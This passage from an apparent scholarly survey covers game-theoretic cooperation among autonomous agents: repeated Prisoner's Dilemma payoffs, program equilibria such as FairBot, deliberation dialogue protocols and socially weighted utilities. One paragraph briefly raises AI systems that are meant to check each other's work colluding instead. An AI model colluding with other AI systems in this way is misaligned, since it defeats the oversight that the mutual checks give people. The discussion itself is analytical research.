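Conte also doubts that self-interested agents can rely on negotiation. She acknowledges that they have used negotiation protocols to cooperate on tasks, but bargaining takes time, and takes longer when each agent represents its own user's particular wishes. Even if our two robots agreed within a second that both should clear the snow, each would then gain 2 by breaking the agreement.

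### Meeting again tomorrow

The firms could sign a contract, with penalties for a robot that breaks it. But as Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) point out in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, a contract that covers every contingency is expensive to write and may be impossible, so the partners still face a dilemma over whatever it leaves out. If the robots will meet again, each can also protect itself by making its future cooperation depend on what the other does today.

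The harshest way to do this is a strategy called grim trigger. The robot clears the snow every morning until the other robot fails to, and from then on never clears it again. Suppose that after each morning there is a probability d that the robots will meet at least once more. If both follow grim trigger, each can expect

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

A robot that defects today gets 5 now and 1 on every later morning:

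5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − d shows that cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which means

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what a robot gains by defecting against a cooperator. The denominator is how much more it gets from defecting against a robot that still cooperates than against one that has stopped.

| Chance of meeting again | Always cooperating | Defecting from today |
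|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

Pollock's agent can follow this strategy without changes to its design. "Clear the snow for as long as the other robot does" is a conditional plan. If d is 0.9 and the other robot uses grim trigger, that plan is worth 16 more than defecting.

The incentive to cooperate disappears if both robots know which meeting will be their last. Suppose they know that they will meet exactly 100 times. Each should defect on the last morning, because there are no later meetings for its choice to affect. Nothing they do on the 99th morning can then change what happens on the 100th, so they should defect on the 99th too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier morning, back to the first.

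Slow detection also weakens it. If a robot can defect for k mornings before the other finds out, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5. With a delay of two mornings, d must be at least 0.71, and with a delay of a week, at least 0.91.

Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. Suppose there is a 1% chance each morning that one of the robots wrongly concludes that the other has defected, perhaps because fresh snow has fallen on a cleared path. Under grim trigger, cooperation then has only about a 37% chance of lasting 100 mornings. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving. But after a single mistake, two robots using it would take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 each, until a second mistake changed the pattern.

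The threshold is lower at the charger, but the punishment is cruder. If all ten robots refrain until one draws, and all draw every night after that, the robot that draws first gains 0.7 once and then loses 2 a night. This deters it if d is at least 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26. But the punishment hurts each of the nine robots that refrained as much as the one that drew, and a single faulty robot can trigger it.

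Even with a high d and perfect detection, self-interest doesn't require the robots to cooperate. If one robot is going to defect every morning, the other's best response is to do the same, so constant defection remains an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues point out that anyone explaining cooperation in repeated play must also explain how the players settle on the cooperative equilibrium.

When the future matters enough, a little optimism about the other robot can make it rational to cooperate. Suppose d is 0.9 and the first robot thinks the second will use either grim trigger or constant defection.

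| First robot | Second uses grim trigger | Second always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Uses grim trigger | 30 | 9 |
| Always defects | 14 | 10 |

The first robot risks losing 1 to gain 16, so it should use grim trigger if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 17 chance that the second robot will do the same.

Agents that meet only once can't punish each other like this, but others may do it for them. Conte observes that agents in a market all want others to see them as possible partners, and she mentions Kasbah, an online marketplace that kept a record of its agents' reputations. A bad reputation then exposes a cheat to punishment, as a second meeting would, provided that the cheat can't come back under a new name.

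### Choosing a disposition instead of an act

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted a reason to cooperate that would hold even if the robots never met again and nobody else found out. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he distinguished two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act that is best for it, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with agents it expects to cooperate, as long as this leaves it better off than if everyone defected. It defects against everyone else, which makes it hard to exploit.

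If every agent could see every other agent's disposition, constrained maximisation would be the better choice. Two constrained maximisers would each get 3 from their interaction, while a straightforward maximiser would get only 1 because nobody would cooperate with it. Gauthier realised that people can only partly read each other, so he worked out how accurate their judgement would have to be for constrained maximisation to remain the better choice.

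Dividing the payoffs by 5 gives 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which doesn't change which option is better. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, let p be the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, let q be the chance that it is taken in and exploited. All other meetings end in mutual defection, which is worth 0.2. The average payoffs are then:

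Constrained: 0.2 + 0.4rp − 0.2(1 − r)q

Straightforward: 0.2 + 0.8rq

The 0.4 is the gain from cooperation, the 0.2 after the minus sign is the loss from being a victim, and the 0.8 is the gain from exploiting one. The constrained disposition pays better if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

| Proportion constrained | How many times likelier recognition must be than exploitation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.5 |
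| 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 |

If half the population is constrained, with a recognition rate of 0.8 and an exploitation rate of 0.2, constrained agents average 0.34 and straightforward maximisers 0.28. If the exploitation rate rises to 0.4, straightforward maximisers do better, averaging 0.36 against 0.32. However common constrained agents become, they do better only if recognition is more than twice as likely as exploitation. The first few constrained agents have a much harder time because they rarely meet anyone to cooperate with.

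Critics object that this justifies having the disposition but not acting on it. If the first robot has correctly recognised the second as constrained, and the second is already clearing the snow, the first would still gain by driving past. Thomas Hobbes's "Fool" raises a similar problem when he asks why it should be against reason to break a covenant when doing so would benefit him. Hobbes relied on a powerful sovereign to enforce covenants, whereas Gauthier thought rational agents could hold themselves to their agreements.

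Gauthier replies that the second robot cooperates only because the first really is disposed to cooperate. A robot that would drive past at the last moment is a straightforward maximiser, and if the second robot can detect this, it will not cooperate, so the first cannot exploit it. In his view, an agent that rationally chooses a disposition can also rationally act on it.

That step is doubtful. Suppose a sponsor pays a robot's firm 100 to install a program that will drive the robot into a wall on Friday, causing 10 worth of damage. Installing the program is worthwhile, but on Friday hitting the wall is still a loss of 10. Gauthier can reply that hitting the wall is unconnected to any scheme of cooperation, but this appeals to something besides the advantage of having the disposition. He later stopped describing rational cooperation as constrained maximisation, but still thought that a rational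 agent may sometimes take less than it could get.

An agent built to Pollock's design would struggle to keep the disposition in any case. It might adopt a plan to cooperate with constrained maximisers because the plan would win their trust. Once it had their trust, deleting the plan would have a positive marginal expected value, so the agent would delete it. To remain constrained, it would need something closer to a BDI agent's intention, which it would not reconsider even when doing so would increase expected value.

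A designer can avoid the philosophical dispute by building the disposition into the machine. The designer then makes only one choice, which program to install, and a constrained program may serve the designer better if others can recognise it. But a program that only looked constrained would serve the designer even better, so designers also have an incentive to fake the constraint.

### Programs that read each other

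Computer programs are much easier to inspect than people, and in *Artificial Morality* (1992) the philosopher Peter Danielson turned Gauthier's idea into artificial players that could examine one another's programs before they moved. He thought a constrained maximiser was more generous than self-interest required, because it would cooperate even with a player that was going to cooperate whatever it did. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only when that is necessary to get cooperation back, and exploits players that cooperate unconditionally.

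In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed a general theory of this kind of arrangement. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses the player's act. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example, now called CliqueBot, appeared in the 1980s. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects.

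Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects against it and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the programs play only once. The difficulty about the moment of action also disappears, because by then the player can't change the program it submitted.

Tennenholtz proved that equilibria of this kind can yield any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the snow game that minimum is 1. So the two firms could also submit a pair of programs under which the second robot always clears the snow and the first clears it half the time at random, and each program defects if the other is not the expected one. The first robot then averages 4 and the second 1.5. The second firm is worse off than under equal cooperation, but it would get no more than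 1 if it submitted a different program. Self-interest explains why neither firm would leave either arrangement, but it doesn't determine which one they should enter.

Exact matching is also fragile. CliqueBot will defect against a copy of itself that differs only by a comment in the code, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out about a program of the same kind. If two firms independently wrote their own versions, the programs would defect against each other and the firms would get 1 each. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would then have to decide in advance which programs to include.

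An alternative is to run the other program and see what it does, but if each program begins by running the other, neither will ever finish. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

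It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The answer depends on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic:

1. Let A be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If A has a proof, each FairBot will find that the other provably cooperates, and will cooperate itself, so A will be true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 by examining the two programs. It can therefore prove "if A is provable, then A is true".
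4. Löb's theorem says that a system which can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So A has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") that looks only for proofs up to a certain length. Two copies still cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough.

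FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, much as Danielson's player does, but still cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots.

Relying on proofs would rule out many of the agents now in use, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Simulation only requires running the opponent, but two programs that simulate each other could continue forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise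 it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates outright and the rest copy it. With ε at 0.01, the chain contains 100 programs on average.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
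|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program, ε = 0.01 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat because it starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, though it does this within a series of simulations. The probability 1 − ε corresponds to the chance of meeting again. An opponent that always defects gets 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is less than 3 only if ε is below 0.5. A designer should set ε lower than that, because an opponent that defects some of the time can gain slightly if ε is above one third.

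The proof-based and simulation-based FairBots also cooperate with each other, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), so designers wouldn't all have to choose the same method.

Simulation is harder to use in larger groups. If each of the ten robots at the charger simulated the other nine 99% of the time, every simulation would start about nine more, and their number would grow out of control. A robot that simulated just one other, chosen at random, might see it draw extra power but not know whether it was cheating or punishing someone else. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets them coordinate when to stop simulating. With this shared sequence, the programs can support any feasible payoffs that leave every player strictly above its minimum. Cooper and colleagues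 also prove that without it, no simulation-based program can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's exact matching can.

Most agents won't be able to read each other's entire source code. A firm might let outsiders query its robot without revealing how it works, or two agents might know only that they run on the same underlying model. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program only partial information about its opponent. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information let equilibria sustain more cooperation. It also increased cooperation in a selection model where higher-scoring programs become more common. With no information, the game was the same as the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

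All these results depend on each robot running the program it shows to others. A firm that displayed FairBot but secretly ran a program that always defects would get a payoff of 5 against a real FairBot. The firms therefore need a way to check which program is running, and they may have to rely on a third party for this.

### Those who cannot answer back

A purely self-interested agent can gain by cooperating with others whose conduct depends on its own. The children who scatter when the delivery robot drives through the park give it no such incentive, because they won't block its path tomorrow in return and have no program that cooperates only if the robot does. A parent might complain to the firm, which would give the robot a reason to avoid the children, but that reason would be the parent's power to complain. PrudentBot also defects against unconditional cooperators, while FairBot cooperates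 with them, and by the standard of self-interest this makes PrudentBot an improvement.

Cooperation between agents can also be bad for everyone else. Suppose the robots' firms face the same payoffs when they set prices, so that cooperating means keeping prices high. Their customers are better off if the firms fail to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work collude instead. They see the effect of transparency on cooperation as a reason to control what such systems can learn about one another.

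Castelfranchi told the panel that there are two ways to make an independent agent take account of the group. One is to change its incentives, for example by taxing pollution. The other is to give it motives such as sympathy or loyalty, which may lead it to make sacrifices. He noted that human societies use both, and wanted researchers to test where each works better. In reply to the panel's question about society, the economist Ken Binmore said that a workable society "cannot rely on people being saints", and that only arrangements in equilibrium will last. His warning applies to any system that must admit agents built by strangers, since some of those agents will take whatever they can get. It applies less to a designer who is building a whole fleet and can decide what all ten robots at the charger will care about.

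## Reasoning with other agents through dialogue

Pollock's agent could ask the park keeper whether a gate was open, but its design did not allow for another agent's suggestions or objections. Hitchcock later helped to design dialogues that allow for both. *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons 2001) gives rules for conversations in which two or more participants try to agree on what to do. *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons 2007) develops these rules into a fuller protocol, which specifies who may say what, and when.

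The rules build on a classification of dialogues by the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. In a persuasion dialogue, one participant already holds a position and tries to persuade the others. In a negotiation, the participants divide something scarce, and each looks after its own interests. A deliberation starts from a need for action, before anyone has committed to an answer. The participants may judge proposals by different criteria, but they aren't trying to reconcile competing interests. If they are unwilling to share information or preferences, Hitchcock and colleagues would call the dialogue a negotiation.

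### Eight stages and a public record

A deliberation has eight stages:

1. **Open.** Someone raises a governing question, such as where to go for dinner, and at least one other participant joins.
2. **Inform.** They discuss goals, constraints, relevant facts, and the criteria for judging proposals.
3. **Propose.** They suggest actions.
4. **Consider.** They comment on the proposals.
5. **Revise.** They change the proposals, the goals or even the question in response to the comments.
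6. **Recommend.** Someone puts one action forward for a decision.
7. **Confirm.** If everyone has accepted it, they all state their acceptance again.
8. **Close.** The dialogue ends.

Participants can return to most stages as often as they like, but they must share information before anyone proposes an action, and someone must propose an action before anyone can comment on it. The Revise stage draws on the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who thought an objection should often lead people to modify a proposal instead of dropping it. For example, if someone objects that malicious relatives could abuse a law permitting euthanasia, its supporters can amend it to require the patient's consent in advance.

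Each participant has a public record, called a commitment store, which all the others can read. In the 2001 version, the moves affect it as follows:

| Move | What the participant does | Effect on its record |
|---|---|---|
| Open or enter | Starts or joins the dialogue | None |
| Propose | Suggests a fact, goal, action or other item | None |
| Assert | Vouches for such an item | Adds the item |
| Prefer | Ranks one action above another | Adds the ranking |
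| Ask to justify | Challenges another participant's assertion | None, but the other must defend the assertion or retract it |
| Move | Asks everyone to decide on an action | Adds the action |
| Retract | Takes back an assertion, ranking or recommendation | Deletes the entry |
| Withdraw | Leaves the dialogue | None |

A participant can't rank two actions until someone has evaluated both, so the others always have reasons to examine. In this version, a participant who disagrees with a recommended action says nothing. According to *Missing Phases of Deliberation Dialogue for Real Applications* (Walton, Toniolo and Norman, 2014), the 2007 protocol also has a "reject" move.

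### Two robots and one corridor

Suppose a robot at the west end of a hospital corridor has to take blood samples to the laboratory at the east end. Another robot at the east end has to take hot meals to a ward at the west end. The corridor is too narrow for them to pass each other. Crossing takes 4 minutes, so if they take turns, one load arrives after 4 minutes and the other after 8.

The sample robot opens a dialogue by asking how both loads should get through, and the meal robot joins. Each asserts the goal of delivering both loads within 6 minutes, which adds the goal to both records. Each then proposes to go first. These proposals don't go on the record, so neither robot has to defend its own. The sample robot asserts that the samples will take 8 minutes if the meals go first, and the meal robot asserts that the meals will take just as long if the samples go first. Both evaluations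 go on the record and show that neither proposal meets the goal.

The meal robot now proposes that they meet in the middle, exchange loads and drive back. They would drive in for 2 minutes, exchange loads for 1 minute and drive out for 2 minutes, so both loads would arrive after 5 minutes. This works only if both loads are on standard trays. Each robot asserts that its own load is, and these facts go on the record. The sample robot moves that they exchange loads, and the meal robot asserts the exchange as the action to take. Both confirm, and one withdraws from the dialogue.

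Neither robot could have made a good case for the exchange on its own. Suppose each knew about its own tray but thought there was only a 0.3 chance that the other's was standard. If the trays didn't match, the robots would have to back out and take turns, delivering the loads after 8 and 12 minutes.

| Option | Combined delivery time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Take turns | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Exchange, as judged by a robot that knows only its own tray | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 |
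| Exchange, once both robots know about both trays | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Hitchcock and colleagues point out that the best option for a group can look worse than another to every member until they pool what they know. They therefore reject a common rule in agent design that an agent may say only what it already has an acceptable argument for. Under that rule, the meal robot would not have suggested the exchange. The "propose" move lets it suggest the exchange without endorsing it.

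Pollock's agent could also have asked about the other tray, but only after thinking of the exchange. His theory does not specify where such ideas come from. Suggestions from others are one source, and a designer could add them as input to Pollock's planning loop.

### How another agent can attack a plan

The protocol gives participants a chance to object but doesn't tell them what to look for. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, provide a standard form for an argument about action:

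In circumstances R, we should do A, to bring about new circumstances S, which will realise goal G, which will promote value V.

An argument of this form creates a presumption in favour of the action, which stands unless someone raises a critical question that the proponent can't answer satisfactorily. Walton proposed a simpler scheme with four such questions, and Atkinson and colleagues expanded them to sixteen by separating the result of an action from the goal and the value behind it.

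They explain the separation with the example of a man in Liverpool who plans to catch a train to London because a friend is about to leave for Australia. If he only wants to be in London on time, he could get there another way, such as by driving. If his goal is to see the friend, he could drive to Heathrow and say goodbye there. If he cares about the friendship, a telephone call and an apology might be enough. Someone who knows only that he wants to catch the train can't tell which of these suggestions would help.

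The argument holds only if R is the case, doing A in R leads to S, G is true in S, and G promotes V. An opponent can deny any of these claims, propose an alternative, point to a side effect, or argue that part of the plan is impossible.

Suppose the sample robot argues that it should go first. The samples are ready (R), and if it crosses now (A), they will be in the laboratory in 4 minutes (S), in time for testing (G), which will help doctors make accurate diagnoses (V). The meal robot could raise these questions:

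| Critical question | Possible objection | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | The samples are not ready, because one tube has no label | Check the tubes |
| Will the action have the stated result? | The floor is wet, so crossing will take 7 minutes | Check the floor |
| Is there another way to realise the goal? | Exchanging loads would get the samples there in 5 minutes | Compare the plans |
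| Does the action have a side effect that demotes another value? | The meals will be cold, and the patients will eat less | Decide how much nutrition matters compared with a quick diagnosis |

Atkinson and colleagues class the first two as disputes about what is true and the last two as disputes about what is best. The robots can settle the first two by looking. The last dispute may remain even when they agree on all the facts, because two agents can rationally rank values differently. The robots can then use the questions to find exactly where they disagree, but not to decide which ranking to adopt.

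Most of the questions would also be useful to an agent reasoning alone. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Justifying Actions by Accruing Arguments*, model a single agent and set aside only five of the sixteen questions because they arise from differences between agents. Three of these concern the language agents use to describe the situation, one concerns whether a goal promotes a value, and one concerns whether the value is legitimate. A designer could therefore have Pollock's agent ask itself the other eleven. But the agent might answer them from the same incomplete information that produced the plan, whereas another agent may know about the wet floor. The five excluded questions also matter to the charge of solipsism, since they let someone else challenge what the agent counts as a good reason.

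Atkinson and colleagues make a similar criticism of BDI agents. Such an agent chooses from a library of plans using a measure of value that its designer fixed in advance, so it can't consider an option or a drawback that the designer overlooked. Dialogue helps only if the agent can represent what it hears. If the sample robot's program has no action for exchanging loads, the meal robot's suggestion will fail when the sample robot checks whether the action is possible.

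### When a means is permissible

None of the sixteen questions asks whether an action is permissible. An agent that objects to blocking a fire exit would have to say that doing so demotes a value such as safety, and the others could then decide that speed matters more. Hitchcock's *Instrumental Rationality*, a paper from a 2010 workshop on argumentation among artificial agents, gives permissibility a place of its own. On his account, reasoning from an end to a means starts with an intention to bring about some goal and needs five premises:

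1. The means would immediately contribute to realising the goal.
2. The goal is achievable.
3. The means is permissible.
4. No alternative means is preferable.
5. The side effects do not outweigh the benefits of achieving the goal.

The conclusion is a decision to bring about the means. If the agent can't do that directly, it repeats the reasoning until it reaches a means it can carry out. Hitchcock allows an agent with limited resources to cut the reasoning short.

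An example in Lewiński's *Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (2014) shows why practical reasoning needs something like the third premise. A family needs to save money, and it would save a lot if it stopped feeding the children. If good practical reasoning requires only a goal and an action that leads to it, the parents should let them starve. Lewiński adds the condition that no better reasons exist for doing something else. Hitchcock's third premise rules out the plan more directly, and does so even if nobody has thought of another way to save.

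Hitchcock's scheme therefore partly answers his complaint that Pollock's model can't accommodate moral constraints. If a means is impermissible, the reasoning fails however much the agent would like the result. But the scheme doesn't include a standard of permissibility. A designer could use the law, the agent's promises or a group's decisions. A designer could also count any means the agent doesn't dislike as permissible, and the agent would then be no less egoistic than Pollock's. The fourth and fifth premises have similar gaps, since they don't specify who must prefer the alternative or whose benefits count.

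The scheme also starts from an intention that the agent already has. The fifth premise weighs the benefits of achieving the goal, but none of the premises is about whether the agent was right to want it. Hitchcock admired Pollock's theory for allowing that kind of criticism. Pollock's tests for the goal could be combined with Hitchcock's premises for the means.

An agent could work through all five premises alone, so the scheme doesn't by itself answer the charge of solipsism. In a deliberation dialogue, though, another participant could ask the agent to justify its claim that a means is permissible, and the agent would then have to defend the claim or retract it. This would reveal the agent's standard so that others could criticise it, though it wouldn't provide a correct standard either.

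### Whether the dialogue improves the decision

Much of the early work on these protocols tested whether a dialogue could run. Hitchcock and colleagues proved that their moves are enough to carry out all eight stages. They also noted that the rules leave agents much freedom in what to say, so each agent needs further mechanisms for recognising problems, proposing options and judging what others propose. Atkinson and colleagues wrote a Java program that let two people argue under their protocol and checked that each move was legal. The protocol worked, but people needed to know the underlying theory to choose the right moves.

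Walton and colleagues complained in 2014 that researchers typically proved formal properties of their systems and gave examples without rigorously evaluating whether the systems were effective. They also thought the 2007 protocol handled new information poorly. For example, they describe a man whose scanner still prints a black line down every page after he follows the manufacturer's instructions. An agent helping him must record that the instructions have failed, or it will keep recommending them.

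They argue that the protocol allows new facts only in the Inform stage. This restriction seems less serious than they suggest, because participants can return to that stage, as the robots did when they discussed their trays. But none of the stages prompts participants to check whether the situation has changed. Walton and colleagues tested a system in which agents shared such changes during the dialogue, and report that this sharing was fundamental to better outcomes when new information kept arriving.

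They also question what counts as success. The protocol requires unanimity, so a dialogue that ends without agreement appears to have failed, even if the participants have discovered serious flaws in their proposals. A unanimous decision can also be a bad one.

A fair test would compare the group's decision with what the same agents would have chosen without talking, and with what one agent would have chosen with all their information. It would also count the time spent talking. In the corridor, exchanging loads saves 2 minutes in total compared with a fixed rule that samples go first. Every minute of discussion delays both loads, so if the robots talk for more than a minute, following the rule would have been better.

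### When the participants don't share the problem

The two hospital robots wanted both loads to arrive quickly. Suppose instead that they belong to rival firms and each cares only about its own load. A robot's load arrives in 4 minutes if it goes first, 5 if the robots make the exchange, and 8 if it goes second. The meal robot can claim that its tray isn't standard, which rules out the exchange, and that its meals are too urgent to wait. If the sample robot believes these claims, the meals arrive 1 minute sooner than they would with the exchange, and the samples arrive 3 minutes later.

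The public record offers limited protection against lying. The sample robot can ask the meal robot to justify its claims and may catch a contradiction, but it won't catch a consistent liar. Atkinson and colleagues state that the commitments in their protocol may be unrelated to an agent's real beliefs. Their program can check whether a move is legal but not whether it is sincere.

The robots might bargain even without lying. If the samples will spoil in 10 minutes and the meals will only get cooler, the meal robot can refuse every proposal except going first. Because agreement must be unanimous, whichever participant loses least from delay has this power. Hitchcock and colleagues suggest majority voting as a later extension, but that wouldn't help with only two participants. Atkinson and colleagues also found that uncooperative players could stall a dialogue with legal moves.

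Hitchcock and colleagues could reply that these robots are negotiating, so a protocol for deliberation doesn't apply to them. That is correct by their definition, but it means the protocol is for agents that already treat the problem as shared, and doesn't give agents a reason to treat it that way.

The participants can also break their agreement once the dialogue closes, like the robots that might agree to clear the snow, because the protocol governs only what they say. Even before then, the meal robot could retract its acceptance without the sample robot's consent, and the entry would disappear from the meal robot's record.

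## Giving weight to other agents' interests and to norms

The two snow-clearing robots each received a payoff of 1 because neither considered how its choice affected the other. A designer could make each robot count the other's payoff as well as its own, or give both a rule requiring them to clear the snow. Either change would address the charge of egoism without requiring the robots to communicate.

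### How much weight is enough

Suppose each robot values an outcome at

value = own payoff + w × other's payoff

where w is the weight it gives to the other robot. A robot with w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = 1 counts both payoffs equally.

| | Other robot clears | Other robot leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear the snow** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **Leave it** | 5 | 1 + w |

Clearing is better when w is above 2/3 if the other robot clears, and when w is above 1/4 if it doesn't. A robot with w above 2/3 will therefore clear the snow whatever the other does, and two such robots get 3 each. When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, each robot does best by doing the opposite of the other. Two robots with w = 0.5 could end up with one always clearing the snow and the other always driving past. Their total payoff would be 5, compared with 2 for selfish robots, but all of it would go to the robot that drives past.

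In a larger group, a smaller weight can be enough. An extra draw at the charger gives a robot 0.7 but reduces the other nine robots' total by 2.7, so a robot will forgo it once w exceeds about 0.26.

A robot with w above 2/3 gets 0 against a selfish robot, which gets 5. Cooperating still makes sense by the first robot's own measure. With w = 1, it values being exploited at 5 and mutual defection at 2, so it has no reason to stop clearing the snow unless stopping would teach the other robot to cooperate.

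### Socially rational agents

The computer scientist Nicholas Jennings and his colleagues built several agents on this idea. Hogg and Jennings (1997), in *Socially Rational Agents*, described the usual practice of maximising one's own utility as solipsistic, five years before Hitchcock's paper on Pollock. The work is based on the principle of social rationality from Jennings and Campos (1997), in *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents*. Under this principle, a member of a responsible society may select an action if its joint benefit to the agent and the society exceeds its joint loss. Clearing the snow passes this test, since it raises the robots' total from 5 to 6 if the other robot also clears and from 2 to 5 if it doesn't. The principle permits any action with a net joint benefit but doesn't require the best one.

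Kalenka and Jennings (1999), in *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, tested decision functions on agents that unloaded lorries at a warehouse. They described a benevolent function, under which an agent accepts every request for help. They proposed a socially responsible principle and concluded that it let both the individual agent and the whole system perform well.

Hogg and Jennings (2001) report the fullest experiments in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*. Their agents maximised a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, a measure from the economist John Harsanyi. Six agents called firebosses each guarded one region of a simulated park and controlled one, two or three bulldozers. A fireboss with a fire could ask another to lend a bulldozer, but this left the lender exposed if a fire broke out in its own region. Asking also took time, and the other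 fireboss might refuse. The less land an agent lost, the higher its utility. Each run had between two and six fires, and the results were averages over 12 runs.

Hogg and Jennings compared the five attitudes below. The last two columns show why the weights matter, using invented figures in which a loan would save the borrower 10 hectares and the time spent asking is not counted.

| Attitude | Weight on own utility : others' | Asks if the lender's expected loss is below | Lends if its own expected loss is below |
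|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 : 0 | Always asks | Never lends |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 : 0.25 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Balanced | 0.5 : 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Social tendency | 0.25 : 0.75 | 3.3 | 30 |
| Selfless | 0 : 1 | Never asks | Always lends |

Only balanced agents ask for exactly the loans that others like them will grant. Agents with a selfish tendency make requests that the others refuse, while agents with a social tendency leave idle some bulldozers that could save land elsewhere.

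The experiments mostly fit this pattern. When all six agents had the same attitude, balanced agents lost the least land across the park. Selfish agents did badly when bulldozers were scarce, because they wasted time asking for help that nobody would give. Selfless agents lost less land than selfish ones, but they missed chances to borrow and so lost more than balanced ones.

Agents with a social tendency did well across the park, but the one sample agent whose individual results Hogg and Jennings reported did very badly when bulldozers were scarce. They suggest that scarcity made bulldozers so valuable that agents still asked for them but then refused to lend them. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the weights, since an agent that gives others' interests three times the weight of its own should lend readily.

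Hogg and Jennings then made 25%, 50% or 75% of the agents selfish. Selfless agents suffered more from this than balanced ones, which kept a bulldozer when they needed it more than the agent asking for it. But a few selfish agents improved the overall performance of a selfless society because, unlike the selfless agents, they were willing to ask for the spare bulldozers.

Balanced agents' success is not very surprising, because they were trying to minimise the total land lost, which was how the experiment measured success. The finding that agents could also waste resources by caring too little about themselves is more informative.

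In a further version, agents adjusted their weights to the circumstances and considered fewer other agents when time was short. This improved individual performance by almost 50% in some conditions. Agents that also learned who tended to lend did even better, although a single learner among selfish agents gained little.

### Goals instead of utilities

David, Sichman and Coelho (1999), in *On being responsible*, objected that social rationality measures only costs and benefits and ignores the goals that move agents to act. They also considered joint utility computationally demanding, and objected that an agent following the principle can't set aside the goal of maximising it for a competing goal. They proposed that an agent may adopt another's goal if it knows that one of its own actions would achieve that goal. They argued that in a large society like the internet, it is easier to see what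 others are trying to do than to work out what would maximise their utility.

This works well when helping takes little effort. If one delivery robot sees another stuck behind a fallen branch, it can move the branch without estimating anyone's utility. But David and colleagues assumed for their preliminary version that agents' goals don't conflict. When two robots want the same bulldozer, knowing both goals isn't enough to decide which one should have it, while the weighted sum at least gives an answer.

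### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. If knowing that someone is torturing a prisoner makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sen thought acting from sympathy is egoistic in an important sense, because the other person's welfare affects your own. Commitment can lead you to choose an option you expect to be worse for you than an available alternative.

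In the formula, w can be read in two ways. In an agent of Pollock's design, w would measure how much more the agent likes its situation when the other agent does well. This is sympathy, and if the agent stopped enjoying the other's success, it should stop caring about it, as Pollock's test implied for the tired parent. w could instead measure how much the other's payoff counts in the agent's decisions, whether or not the agent enjoys it.

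Hogg and Jennings come closer to commitment. They give each agent separate individual and social preferences because they think a single utility function would hide how and why the agent decides. The model is social in that the agent considers others' interests separately from its own. The choice of weight is still individualist, since the model provides no grounds for calling w = 0 a mistake. Sen suggested that people can also rank their own preference rankings. An agent that acts on w = 0 could then judge that acting on w = 1 would be better, but it would need a standard for that judgement too.

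### Whose welfare counts, and how much

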